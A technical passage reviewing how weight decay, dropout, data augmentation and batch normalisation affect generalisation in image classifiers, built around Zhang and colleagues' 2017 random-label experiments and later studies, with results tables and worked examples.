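| Perceptron, one hidden layer | – | – | 50.39% | 50.51% |

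Without cropping and weight decay, the small Inception's test accuracy fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. Nearly all of this drop came from removing cropping. Weight decay lowered Inception's accuracy by 0.26 points with cropping and raised it by 0.28 points without. Both differences are within the sampling error, which is about 0.3 points for 10,000 test images. Weight decay raised AlexNet's accuracy more, by 1.3 to 1.6 points. With weight decay on, every network still fitted at least 99.8% of the true training labels.

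On ImageNet, Zhang's group trained the full Inception V3 and included dropout.

| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18% | 77.84% | 14.3 |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33% | 72.95% | 19.4 |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60% | 67.18% | 23.4 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53% | 59.80% | 39.7 |
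| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18% | 0.09% | 91.1 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81% | 0.12% | 87.7 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20% | 0.11% | 95.1 |

Removing dropout and weight decay lowered test accuracy by 4.9 points, and removing augmentation as well lowered it by another 13.2. Compared with no regularisation, augmentation alone raised accuracy by 13.2 points and weight decay alone raised it by 7.4. Together these gains exceed the 18.0 points from using all three methods, so the methods' effects partly overlap.

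Later papers sometimes understate the effect of weight decay in these runs. *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2017 paper as finding an improvement of about 1–2% on ImageNet. That figure is closer to AlexNet's gain on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the gain on ImageNet was several times larger.

Early stopping might also have helped on ImageNet. The unregularised network's test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training but ended at 59.80%, and with weight decay it peaked at 72.57% but ended at 67.18%. Zhang and colleagues call these gains potential because they used the test results to find the peaks. They saw no such benefit on CIFAR-10.

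They also argued that changing the architecture brings larger gains than regularisation. The unregularised Inception V3 ranked the right label in its top five for 80.38% of test images, not far below the 83.6% of the regularised AlexNet that won the 2012 competition. But regularisation raised Inception's accuracy by 13.5 points to 93.92%, which is only 10.3 points above AlexNet's. On this rough comparison, regularisation mattered at least as much as the architecture.

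The ImageNet runs cover four of the eight possible combinations of data augmentation, weight decay and dropout with true labels, and three with random labels. Dropout appears in only one true-label run, together with both other regularisers, so its separate contribution is unknown. None of the random-label runs in the published tables used augmentation, which had the largest effect on test accuracy. Adding dropout to weight decay raised the share of random labels that the network fitted from 87.81% to 91.18%, although a regulariser that limits capacity should have lowered it. Only one run is reported per setting, so the difference may only reflect how far training had progressed.

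### Whether regularisation is necessary or sufficient

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". By "generalization error" they mean the gap between training and test accuracy. Read literally, the claim that regularisation is unnecessary doesn't fit the ImageNet runs, in which removing it widened the gap from 14 points to 40. The perceptrons on CIFAR-10 had gaps of 47 to 49 points with or without weight decay, so nothing kept the gap small there.

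The claim is much stronger for test accuracy. The unregularised Inception V3 fitted 99.53% of its training labels and still classified 59.80% of new images correctly, about 600 times the rate of guessing among 1,000 classes. On the classical account, an overparameterised network that fits its training data this closely without explicit regularisation should be close to useless on new images. Zhang's group switched off all three regularisers at once, so none could have compensated for the absence of another.

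This version of the claim also holds for a newer architecture. *Dropout Universality* (2026) reports on a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with neither dropout nor weight decay. The model's final test accuracy was 72.15%, almost the same as its best during training.

The argument that regularisation is not sufficient for generalisation rests on the experiments with random labels. With dropout and weight decay on, Inception V3 fitted 91.18% of the random labels, and its test accuracy was no better than chance. But no method can beat chance on random labels, so the gap between training and test accuracy can stay small only if the network does not fit them. Strong enough regularisation would prevent the fit, because as λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and training and test accuracy both fall to chance, which closes the gap. Even an ordinary setting can prevent a fit, as it did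 for the small AlexNet, which failed to converge on random labels with weight decay.

Whether weight decay and dropout prevent memorisation therefore depends on their strength. At the strengths researchers choose for real photographs, a large network can usually still memorise its training set, so preventing memorisation cannot be how they make it generalise. They may still steer training towards a better solution among those that fit the data, and the network's 18-point gain on ImageNet suggests that some form of regularisation does this.

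Switching a regulariser off can also exaggerate its importance when the other settings were tuned with it on. Hernández-García and König (2018), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need Weight Decay and Dropout?*, trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with both weight decay and dropout or with neither, at three levels of augmentation. They kept the step sizes and other settings from the original papers. These settings suited the regularised versions, but regularisation still added only 0.13 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.28 on CIFAR-100 for a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights. The smaller network did clearly better on CIFAR-100 without regularisation, but nobody had tuned its weight decay and dropout for that data set.

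Hernández-García and König conclude that weight decay and dropout may be unnecessary if there is enough augmentation, which they do not count as explicit regularisation. In Zhang and colleagues' 2017 ImageNet runs, however, weight decay and dropout together added 4.9 points even with augmentation. One possible reason for the difference is that Hernández-García and König trained on ImageNet for only 20 to 25 passes, which leaves less time to overfit. Both sets of results fit Zhang and colleagues' description of explicit regularisation in deep learning as "more of a tuning parameter".

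### Weight decay as a change to training

D'Angelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on subsets of a five-million-image version of CIFAR-10. On the smaller subsets, where training made many passes over the data, the network reached zero training error with and without weight decay, but its test error was lower with weight decay. Since weight decay did not stop the network from fitting the training data, its benefit needs another explanation.

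Small weights do not seem to explain why weight decay helps. D'Angelo's group trained networks with the same λ but different step sizes, then finished every run with the same small step size. The runs ended with the same training loss and overall weight size, and so the same penalised loss, but their test errors differed. The best results required a large initial step size. If weight decay worked only by making the weights small, these networks should have generalised equally well.

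D'Angelo and colleagues propose that weight decay keeps SGD noisy. Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which never quite reaches zero. With two classes, an image whose correct label leads by a margin m has loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ). That factor falls about 150-fold, from 0.0067 at a margin of 5 to 0.000045 at a margin of 10. Once a network has classified every training image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its weights, which widens the margins. Each image's gradient then shrinks, and so do the random differences between the gradients of different batches. Weight decay limits the growth of the weights, so with a large step size the loss settles well above zero and SGD stays noisy.

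They argue that the noise pushes the network towards weights at which small changes barely affect its outputs. Their conjecture is that the average of the networks that SGD passes through behaves as if training had minimised

L_λ(w) + η · σ² · ‖J(w)‖²

Here σ is the scale of the noise, and ‖J(w)‖² is the sum of the squared rates at which the outputs change with each weight, averaged over the training images. Weight decay would then matter mainly because it keeps σ from vanishing.

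The next table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained without augmentation or momentum. The figures are test errors for a running average of the weights, which smooths out the noise.

| Weight decay λ | Step size 0.001 | Step size 0.01 | Step size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 21% | 11% |
| 0.0025 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 11% | 9% |

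Weight decay made no consistent difference at the smallest step size, but it cut the error from 13% to 9% at the largest. Raising the step size from 0.001 to 0.1 had a greater effect, cutting the error from 33% to 13% without weight decay.

D'Angelo's group also found that the product ηλ largely determines the result. The error was 11% both for a step size of 0.01 with λ = 0.01 and for a step size of 0.1 with λ = 0.001, which have the same product. The rule is less accurate for very small steps. A step size of 0.001 with λ = 0.01 gave an error of 34%, while a step size of 0.01 with λ = 0.001, which has the same product, gave 21%. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models, whose final loss changed little when step size and weight decay varied but their product stayed constant.

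The proposed mechanism remains a conjecture, and one result doesn't fit it well. When D'Angelo and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the weights, larger step sizes gave a smaller ‖J‖, as the theory predicts. When they instead reduced the noise by lowering the step size at the end of training, larger step sizes earlier in training gave a larger ‖J‖. They suggest that lowering the step size changes the solution that SGD is approaching.

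They write in their abstract that weight decay is "never useful as an explicit regularizer", but in their conclusion they write "seldom", which fits the evidence better. In the 2017 ImageNet runs without augmentation, weight decay lowered training accuracy from 99.53% to 90.60% and raised test accuracy, as a classical regulariser should. A noisy training process that keeps the loss above zero could produce the same pattern, so these runs are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

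A modified form of weight decay provides further evidence that a preference for small weights can help even when it doesn't change the loss or conflict with fitting the data. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) shrinks a weight only when the optimiser's own update is already moving it towards zero. In theory, this method settles at a point where the original loss, without any penalty, has zero gradient, and among such points it favours those with smaller weights. Across three networks and three optimisers, it improved ImageNet accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points over ordinary, tuned weight decay.

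Weight decay can also affect how well the network fits its training data. Krizhevsky's group reported in 2012 that it lowered AlexNet's training error, whereas a pure restriction on capacity would raise it. D'Angelo and colleagues found the same effect in language models trained on each text about once, where overfitting is hardly possible. But in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026), a vision transformer trained for one pass through ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, ended with a higher training loss with weight decay than without it.

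The effect of weight decay on stability also depends on the architecture. During training, the loss usually becomes more sharply curved around the current weights, until the steps start to overshoot and the weights oscillate. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* that weight decay consistently slows this sharpening. It dampens the oscillations in convolutional networks. In perceptrons, strong enough weight decay holds the curvature well below the level at which oscillations should begin. Weight decay acts mainly through the effective step size in networks with normalisation layers, whose output does not depend on the size of the weights.

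### Dropout as a remedy for underfitting

Dropout has become less common. Liu and colleagues note that its inventors used a drop rate of 0.5 in 2012, whereas the first vision transformers were trained with a rate of 0.1 on ImageNet and without dropout on a much larger collection of images. Their own tests explain this decline, because the best drop rate fell, in some cases to zero, when they used more training data or a smaller network.

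Liu's group then found that dropout can help a network fit its training data if it is active only at the start. They compared two runs of a small vision transformer, ViT-T, on ImageNet, one without dropout and one with a drop rate of 0.1. The run with dropout had smaller gradients but moved further from its starting weights, which suggested that its steps pointed in more consistent directions. To check this, they measured the angle between each batch's gradient and the gradient of the whole training set, computed with dropout off. For about the first 1,000 steps, the batch gradients were closer to the full gradient with dropout than without it, but after that they were further away.

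This result suggested using dropout early and then turning it off. The table shows ImageNet results for ViT-T, averaged over three runs. Accuracy typically varied between runs by about 0.14 points.

| Training of ViT-T | Test accuracy | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 73.9% | 3.443 |
| Dropout throughout | 67.9% | 3.885 |
| Early dropout | 74.3% | 3.394 |
| Stochastic depth throughout | 72.6% | 3.681 |
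| Early stochastic depth | 74.4% | 3.435 |

Dropout throughout training lowered the network's accuracy by 6 points, while early dropout raised it by 0.4 points and lowered the training loss. The gain is small, but it recurred in other small networks and with a longer training schedule. It disappeared when Liu and colleagues raised the batch size to 8,192. This supports their explanation that early dropout brings each batch's gradient closer to that of the whole training set, because the gradient of a very large batch is already close to it.

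Large networks behaved differently. ViT-B, which has many more weights, normally trains with stochastic depth. Removing it lowered test accuracy from 81.6% to 77.0%, even though it also lowered the training loss from 2.817 to 2.255. Switching it on only after the first 50 passes raised accuracy to 82.3%. Stochastic depth acted here as a classical regulariser, worsening the training fit and improving test accuracy. Augmentation did not make it redundant, contrary to what Hernández-García and König's results might suggest. Even without stochastic depth, the network still classified more than three-quarters of new images correctly.

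Liu and colleagues classify a network as overfitting if ordinary dropout improves its test accuracy, and as underfitting if it does better without. Dropout therefore helps overfitting networks by definition. The informative result is that early dropout lowers the training loss, which we would not expect if dropout worked by limiting capacity.

### Current image models

Weight decay is still standard in image networks, while stochastic depth (drop-path) has largely replaced ordinary dropout. *Representative Attention For Vision Transformers* (2026) uses typical ImageNet settings: AdamW with a weight decay of 0.05 for 300 epochs, and a drop-path rate from 0 for the smallest networks to 0.4 for one of the larger ones. It does not list ordinary dropout among its settings. Self-supervised networks use similar settings. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026)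 raises weight decay from 0.04 to 0.1 over the first ten epochs and keeps the drop-path rate at 0.1.

Recent experiments mostly vary the strength of these regularisers rather than switching them off. In Chou's tests, a vision transformer trained for 90 epochs reached between 77.3% and 78.7% accuracy on ImageNet as weight decay varied fourfold. The strength can matter more in self-supervised training. In one setting of *SiamJEPA* (2026), raising λ from 0.05 to 0.1 increased the accuracy of a linear classifier on the learned features from 60.84% to 67.53%, and in another from 63.59% to 65.13%. The advantage appeared late in training. However, in *Growing to See* (2026), raising the rate of stochastic depth from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the classification scores of self-supervised vision transformers by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

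*Systematic Evaluation of Learning Rate Scheduling Strategies Across Heterogeneous Architectures* (2026) covers 3,938 combinations of architecture and training settings, including some without weight decay. Average accuracy was 52.29% without weight decay and between 53.76% and 55.79% at the six nonzero strengths, but the highest accuracy, 86.45%, came from a run without it. The number of runs varied between strengths and the study includes no significance test, so these differences are not evidence that weight decay had an effect.

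## Data augmentation

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of images, each with the same label as the original. It helped more than weight decay in Zhang and colleagues' 2017 experiments, but they published no random-label runs with it. Unlike weight decay and dropout, which work the same way on any kind of data, augmentation relies on knowledge about photographs, for instance that a mirrored photograph of a horse still shows a horse. When other researchers later repeated the random-label test with augmentation, the networks still fitted the labels, but they needed thousands of passes over the training data and learned useful features while fitting them.

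### The alterations and what they do to the loss

Three kinds of alteration are standard. A random resized crop cuts out a rectangle, which may cover as little as 8% of the picture, and stretches it to the network's input size. A flip mirrors the picture left to right, usually with probability one half. Colour changes randomly adjust properties such as brightness and contrast, or convert the picture to greyscale.

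Mixup stretches the definition, because it changes the labels as well. It blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

new image = α · x₁ + (1 − α) · x₂

new label = α · y₁ + (1 − α) · y₂

Each label is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other class, and α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.7, blending a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog produces an image whose label is 70% cat and 30% dog.

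One could make the altered copies in advance and add them to the training set. In practice, training usually draws a fresh alteration each time an image comes up, so the network rarely receives exactly the same numbers twice. Write L(w; x, y) for the loss on image x with label y, and T for a random alteration. Each step then uses the gradient of L(w; T(x), y). Averaged over all possible alterations, this is the gradient of

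L̄(w; x, y) = average over T of L(w; T(x), y)

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) point out in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* that SGD with fresh random alterations at each step is ordinary SGD on L̄, the loss averaged over alterations. The random choice of alteration adds noise to each step, as the random choice of batch does.

### A linear example

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ describes the shape of an object and x₂ the brightness of the picture. The only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and target 1. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit it. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent reaches w₁ = w₂ = ½, because every step changes them equally. For a dark picture of the same object, with x₂ = −1, this model predicts 0 instead of 1.

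If each training step adds 1 to the brightness or subtracts 1 from it, with equal probability, the model trains on the inputs (1, 2) and (1, 0), both with target 1. The only weights that satisfy both w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 and w₁ = 1 are (1, 0), and the prediction for the dark picture is now correct. Augmentation has acted as extra data by turning one example, which left the weights undetermined, into two that determine them.

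The averaged loss leads to the same weights by another route. The errors on the two copies are (1 − w₁ − w₂) − w₂ and (1 − w₁ − w₂) + w₂. When we square them and take the average, the cross terms cancel:

average loss = (1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₂²

The first term is the loss on the original example. The second penalises the weight for brightness, the only input that the alterations change. Adding the altered examples is therefore equivalent to adding this penalty to the loss. Weight decay would also have penalised the weight for shape.

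*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule for linear models with squared loss. If the alterations leave the inputs unchanged on average, the loss averaged over alterations equals the original loss plus the variance of the prediction across them. Adding independent noise of equal strength to every input penalises all squared weights equally, which is weight decay. Setting inputs to zero at random and rescaling the rest gives the penalty derived earlier for dropout.

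The penalty can also bias the model. Suppose brightness does affect the target, with a true weight of c. If brightness in the original pictures varies around zero, independently of shape and by as much as the alterations change it, the averaged loss is lowest at w₂ = c/2, half the correct value. Adding more pictures doesn't correct this, because each one adds its own share of the penalty. Lin and colleagues find that such bias is most harmful when an overparameterised model predicts a number. It does less harm in classification, because a shrunken score can still fall on the right side of the boundary.

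Chen, Dobriban and Lee prove that augmentation helps in the ideal case where altered images are exactly as probable as the originals. Averaging the loss over the altered versions of each image then leaves the expected loss unchanged and reduces how much the loss varies from one training set to another. If the alterations change the distribution of images, augmentation also introduces some bias, which may outweigh the reduction in variance.

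### Whether augmentation counts as explicit regularisation

Zhang and colleagues classed data augmentation as explicit regularisation, along with weight decay and dropout. Hernández-García and König (2018) disagreed in *Data augmentation instead of explicit regularization*, reserving the term for techniques whose sole purpose is to constrain a network's effective capacity. They argued that augmentation does not change capacity but adds examples based on knowledge about images, so they classed it as implicit regularisation, together with SGD and convolutional layers. They concluded more broadly that "it is not necessary to rethink generalization if we instead rethink regularization".

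Their own theoretical discussion makes data augmentation harder to distinguish from weight decay and dropout. They note that weight decay is approximately equivalent to training on slightly noisy examples, and that dropout can be seen as a crude form of augmentation. If so, the techniques differ less in their mathematics than in how much each draws on knowledge about images.

Whether augmentation reduces capacity depends on how capacity is measured. A network can represent the same classifiers with or without augmentation. But Chen, Dobriban and Lee prove that, in their ideal case, the Rademacher complexity of the losses averaged over each image's altered copies is no higher than that of the original losses. To produce an arbitrary pattern of right and wrong answers, a network now has to be right or wrong on all the copies of an image together. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation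 are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) likewise describes both augmentation and weight decay as methods that yield a model of "reduced complexity".

Whether augmentation counts as explicit or implicit regularisation makes little difference to the central result of 2017, because Inception V3 generalised even without it. Augmentation therefore cannot explain that result, although the other implicit regularisers on Hernández-García and König's list might.

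### Augmentation against weight decay and dropout

Hernández-García and König also compared the techniques directly. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and some of them on ImageNet. The CIFAR versions had between 0.8 million and 36.5 million weights. Light augmentation flipped images and shifted them by up to 10% of their size. Heavier augmentation also rotated, scaled and sheared them, and changed their contrast and brightness. The table gives the average gain in accuracy over networks trained without augmentation or regularisers. The last two columns show how much of its full-data accuracy each set-up kept when trained on part of the data.

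| Augmentation | Weight decay and dropout | Relative gain | Kept with 50% of data | Kept with 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | off | – | 88.11% | 58.72% |
| None | on | 3.02% | 83.20% | 58.75% |
| Light | off | 8.46% | 91.47% | 67.55% |
| Light | on | 7.88% | 88.27% | 60.89% |
| Heavier | off | 8.68% | 91.82% | 68.69% |
| Heavier | on | 7.92% | 89.28% | 61.43% |

Light augmentation alone improved accuracy nearly three times as much as weight decay and dropout together, which improved it by 3.02%. Even that figure overstates the benefit of the two regularisers, because Hernández-García and König left out a wide residual network on ImageNet whose accuracy fell by 6.22% with them. The evidence that adding weight decay and dropout to augmentation does harm is much weaker. With light augmentation, removing them improved accuracy in four of eight cases, as one would expect if they made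 no difference.

With less data, the augmented networks without regularisers kept more of their accuracy. Hernández-García and König (2019), in *Further advantages of data augmentation on convolutional neural networks*, found the same pattern when they changed a network's depth. Removing or adding three layers barely affected networks trained with augmentation alone, but those with weight decay and dropout lost a great deal of accuracy in both cases.

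These comparisons test how well existing settings work when the amount of data or the depth of the network changes. Hernández-García and König took the strengths of weight decay and dropout from the papers that introduced the networks, where they had been chosen for the full data and the original depth. They did not tune these strengths again, and they acknowledge that doing so might improve the regularised networks. Augmentation has the practical advantage that its settings depend mainly on the kind of image and so carry over. But the results do not show that a well-chosen weight decay is useless on small data sets.

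### How many images an augmentation is worth

*How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?* (2022) measures the value of an augmentation, at a given training set size, as the number of extra real images a network trained without augmentation would need to reach the same accuracy. To estimate this, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CINIC-10, a data set of about 200,000 images similar to CIFAR-10. They then fitted smooth curves of accuracy against number of images, one without augmentation and one for each kind of augmentation.

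TrivialAug, a strong mixture of flips, crops and a random choice from 14 other alterations, helped about as much as 100,000 extra images when the data set had 50,000. This benefit shrank quickly as the data set grew. Flips alone helped less on small data sets but kept helping up to about 350,000 images, a figure extrapolated from the fitted curve. Geiping and colleagues explain the contrast by the realism of the copies. A mirrored photograph looks like an ordinary photograph, while many TrivialAug pictures do not. When they replaced every training image with a single fixed TrivialAug copy, accuracy fell, although several copies of each image brought a large gain. The linear example behaves similarly, because extra data removes the need for augmentation but not the bias it introduces.

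Augmentation was also more valuable in wider networks. More data reduces its value while wider networks increase it, and these experiments do not show which effect is larger when both grow together. They date from 2022 and mostly use small images in ten classes, so they are a poor guide to how much augmentation contributes to the largest image models of 2026. Augmentation may also remain valuable when new images differ from the training images. On versions of the CIFAR-10 test images with added blur, noise and similar defects, strong augmentation was worth more than almost any number of additional clean images.

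Geiping's group also tested whether augmentation works only by teaching a network to ignore the alterations. They built networks whose answers cannot change when an image is flipped, for example by averaging the predictions for the image and its mirror image. Ordinary networks trained with random flips did better on small and medium-sized data sets, but the flip-invariant networks caught up as the data grew. In another experiment, each of ten classes consisted of rotated versions of a single picture. Neither flipping nor cropping can turn one rotated version into another, yet both improved accuracy, cropping by a wide margin.

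They suggest that part of the benefit comes from noise in training. Without augmentation, the gradients of different batches become nearly identical once the network has fitted its data. Altering the images afresh each time they are used keeps the gradients different until late in training, and the networks end at weights that can change more before the fit gets worse. D'Angelo and colleagues proposed a similar role for weight decay. The evidence for both is mainly correlational, and measures of sharpness, which is how sensitive the fit is to changes in the weights, have not reliably predicted generalisation.

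### Classes that lose accuracy

An augmentation that is harmless for most classes can reduce accuracy on a few. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) compares ImageNet networks trained with random resized crops and with a fixed central crop. On average, 12.3% of the classes did worse with random crops. "Cassette player" lost 22 points of accuracy and "maillot", a kind of swimsuit, lost 21. The harm can also carry over to other tasks. Balestriero and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and then applied it to iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal pictures. Adding random crops during ImageNet training cut the network's accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%.

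Part of the apparent harm comes from the way ImageNet is labelled. In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) varied the smallest area that a crop could cover. Accuracy on "barn spider" was 63% when crops covered at least 70% of the image and 47% when they could cover as little as 8%. ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, so the difference is eight images. They then used newer annotations that accept every plausible label for an image. With these labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping, and the 50 classes whose accuracy had fallen most lost an average of 1 percentage point instead of 5.

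Kirichenko and colleagues attribute the remaining losses to overlap between classes. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car", so the network learns to classify pictures of wheels as cars. Balestriero's group had earlier applied augmentation only to the classes that benefited from it, but the others still deteriorated because the misleading crops came from classes that were still augmented. Kirichenko's group instead weakened cropping for classes like "car", which the network predicted too often, and accuracy on the affected classes rose by 2.5%. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) extends the study of such biases to methods that blend images, such as mixup.

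### Random labels with augmentation

In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues repeated the random-label test with data augmentation. Each training image received one random label, which all its altered copies shared. They altered the images strongly, using random crops, flips, colour changes, conversion to greyscale and mixup. They did not use weight decay or dropout.

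They divided each network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a projector, which turns the features into a label. The encoder was a convolutional network such as ResNet18 without its last layer, and the projector had one hidden layer of 65,536 units. After training, they tested the encoder alone by nearest-neighbour classification. For each test image, they found the 20 training images with the most similar features and predicted the class from their true labels. This test measures whether the encoder places images of the same class close together, separately from the accuracy of the network's own answers, which remained random guesses.

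The next table gives nearest-neighbour accuracy for ResNet18. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training images in 200 classes.

| Data set | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmentation | True labels | True labels, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 83.6% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 50.5% | 68.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

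All the trained networks fitted their training labels perfectly on the unaltered images. Without augmentation, training on random labels made the features worse than an untrained encoder's. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 40.6% for the untrained encoder, which already gives similar pictures similar features, to 12.4%, barely above chance. With augmentation, it rose to 76.2%, close to the 83.6% that true labels gave without augmentation. VGG11, another convolutional network, showed the same pattern. Anagnostidis and colleagues call this benign memorisation, meaning that a network fits random labels perfectly but still has better features than an untrained network. In their survey, Wei and colleagues treat this definition as a way to help explain learning from noisy labels rather than as a general account of memorisation.

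Fitting the labels took far longer than in 2017. For about 3,000 passes through the data, neither the training loss nor the quality of the features improved. Then both began to improve rapidly.

Anagnostidis and colleagues explain the result by a network's capacity, which they define as the largest number of images for which training can fit every possible labelling within a fixed number of steps. CIFAR-10 has fewer images than that, so a network can store each random label separately. Augmentation increases the number of images until the network can no longer do this, and it can then fit the labels only by treating all copies of an image alike.

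They tested both parts of this argument by preparing a fixed number of altered copies of each image. When every copy received its own random label, fitting became harder as the number of copies grew, and with enough copies the network could not fit the labels within 980,000 training steps. When all copies of an image shared a label, the features improved with the number of copies, overtook those of the untrained network and then levelled off. The features of copies of the same image also moved closer together. For an untrained encoder, the distance between two copies of the same image was 0.87 times the distance between different images. Training on random labels raised this ratio to 0.99 without augmentation but lowered it to 0.68 with augmentation, about the same as training on true labels with augmentation.

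A formula for squared loss shows how random labels can leave room for useful learning. Let f₁, …, f_B be the network's outputs for B copies of an image, f̄ their average and y the label. Then

average of ‖fₐ − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + average of ‖fₐ − f̄‖²

This is the same split as in the linear example, and it holds for any network. Only the first term contains the label. The second measures how much the outputs differ between copies, so lowering it requires making those outputs more alike, whether the label is true or random. Some self-supervised methods train networks on a similar quantity without labels.

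The resemblance between copies matters. In one variant, Anagnostidis's group took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and, instead of making altered copies, gave each one 50 different real photographs of the same class. With true labels, these photographs worked better than ordinary augmentation (82.7% against 69.7%). With random labels, they were useless (12.4% against 54.7%). Nothing in a photograph of a cat shows which original cat image it was assigned to, so the network had to memorise each label separately, as it does without augmentation.

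Features in the encoder predicted the true classes well and the random labels no better than chance, while features in the projector did the reverse. The network's design probably contributed to this split, since the projector had more hidden units than Zhang and colleagues' theorem requires to fit 50,000 images. Training failed with a much narrower projector. As Anagnostidis and colleagues acknowledge, the capacity argument explains why augmented copies of one cat image should end up with similar features, but not why images of different cats should.

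### What this changes in the 2017 argument

The main finding of 2017 still holds, because networks could fit random labels even with strong augmentation. Augmentation alone therefore does not guarantee that a network has learned a rule. A perfect fit to random labels is also weaker evidence than it seemed, because the network may have learned something else as well.

The argument about effective capacity becomes less general. Zhang and colleagues relied on SGD fitting random labels in a few times the normal training period, but the network in this experiment made no progress for three thousand passes. By comparison, Hernández-García and König trained one of their CIFAR networks for 350 passes, and Kirichenko's group trained on ImageNet for 88. At those lengths, the network in this experiment would have appeared unable to fit the labels. The delay may be shorter with milder augmentation or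 other training settings, since Anagnostidis and colleagues used mixup and the Adam optimiser.

Their result also explains much of the disagreement over how to classify augmentation. One can describe augmentation either as increasing the number of images that a network of unchanged capacity must fit, or as reducing the number of original photographs whose labels the network can memorise within a fixed training period. On the second description, a limit on capacity might help to explain why networks trained with augmentation generalise, but it cannot explain why the 2017 networks classified new images well without training on altered ones.

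## Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network, using averages over the current batch of training images. It can reduce overfitting, and the small Inception network of 2017 still used it when augmentation, weight decay and dropout were all switched off. Because its inventors mainly wanted to speed up training, Zhang and colleagues counted it as an implicit regulariser and tested the network without it.

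### The computation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, inserted the new step between a unit's weighted sum and its non-linear function. It takes the values x₁, …, xₘ that the unit produces for the m images in a batch and computes

mean: μ = (x₁ + … + xₘ) / m

variance: σ² = ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₘ − μ)²) / m

normalised value: x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

output: yᵢ = γ · x̂ᵢ + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. SGD trains the scale γ and the shift β along with the other weights. In a convolutional layer, the mean and variance are computed over every position in every image of the batch.

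Suppose a unit produces 1, 7, 7 and 9 for four images. The mean is 6, the variance is (25 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so the normalised values are −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. With γ = 6 and β = 2, the outputs are −8, 4, 4 and 8. With γ = 3 and β = 6, the outputs would be the original four numbers, so the layer does not reduce what the network can express.

If one of the images with value 7 instead appears in a batch whose other values are −1, 1 and 1, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is still 3. The normalised value of this image is then 1.67 instead of 0.33, and its output is 12 instead of 4, although the image itself is the same. Since SGD draws the batches at random, batch normalisation adds noise to every image's signal during training.

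A trained network should give the same answer for an image regardless of the other images in the batch. After training, the layer therefore uses a fixed mean and variance, estimated from many training batches. With a stored mean of 4 and a stored standard deviation of 3, the value 7 always gives an output of 8. Batch normalisation works poorly with very small batches. *Spooky Action at a Distance* (2025) cites several papers that attribute this to the switch from batch averages to stored ones, which can differ a lot when the batch is small.

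### Faster training and the 2017 comparison

Ioffe and Szegedy thought training was slow because each layer has to keep adapting as the layers before it change. They called this "internal covariate shift" and designed batch normalisation to reduce it. On ImageNet, their Inception network needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy without batch normalisation and 13.3 million with it. A version with five times the step size and several other changes needed 2.1 million. Without normalisation, the same increase in step size made the weights grow beyond what the computer could represent.

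Ioffe and Szegedy also saw signs of regularisation. Their faster versions worked without dropout and with a fifth of the usual weight penalty. Shuffling the training images more thoroughly, so that the same images did not always share a batch, raised accuracy by about 1%, as one would expect if noise from the other images in a batch is useful. However, adding batch normalisation alone raised the network's best accuracy by only half a point, to 72.7%. The version that reached 74.8% also used 30 times the original step size.

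In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, removing batch normalisation lowered the small Inception's test accuracy from 85.75% to 82.00% without explicit regularisers, and by about 3 points with weight decay. Training accuracy was 100% in all four runs, so batch normalisation must have led SGD to a better solution among those that fit the data. Both versions of the network also fitted all the random labels, so batch normalisation does not prevent memorisation. Without batch normalisation or explicit regularisers, the network's test accuracy was still more than eight times the 10% expected from guessing.

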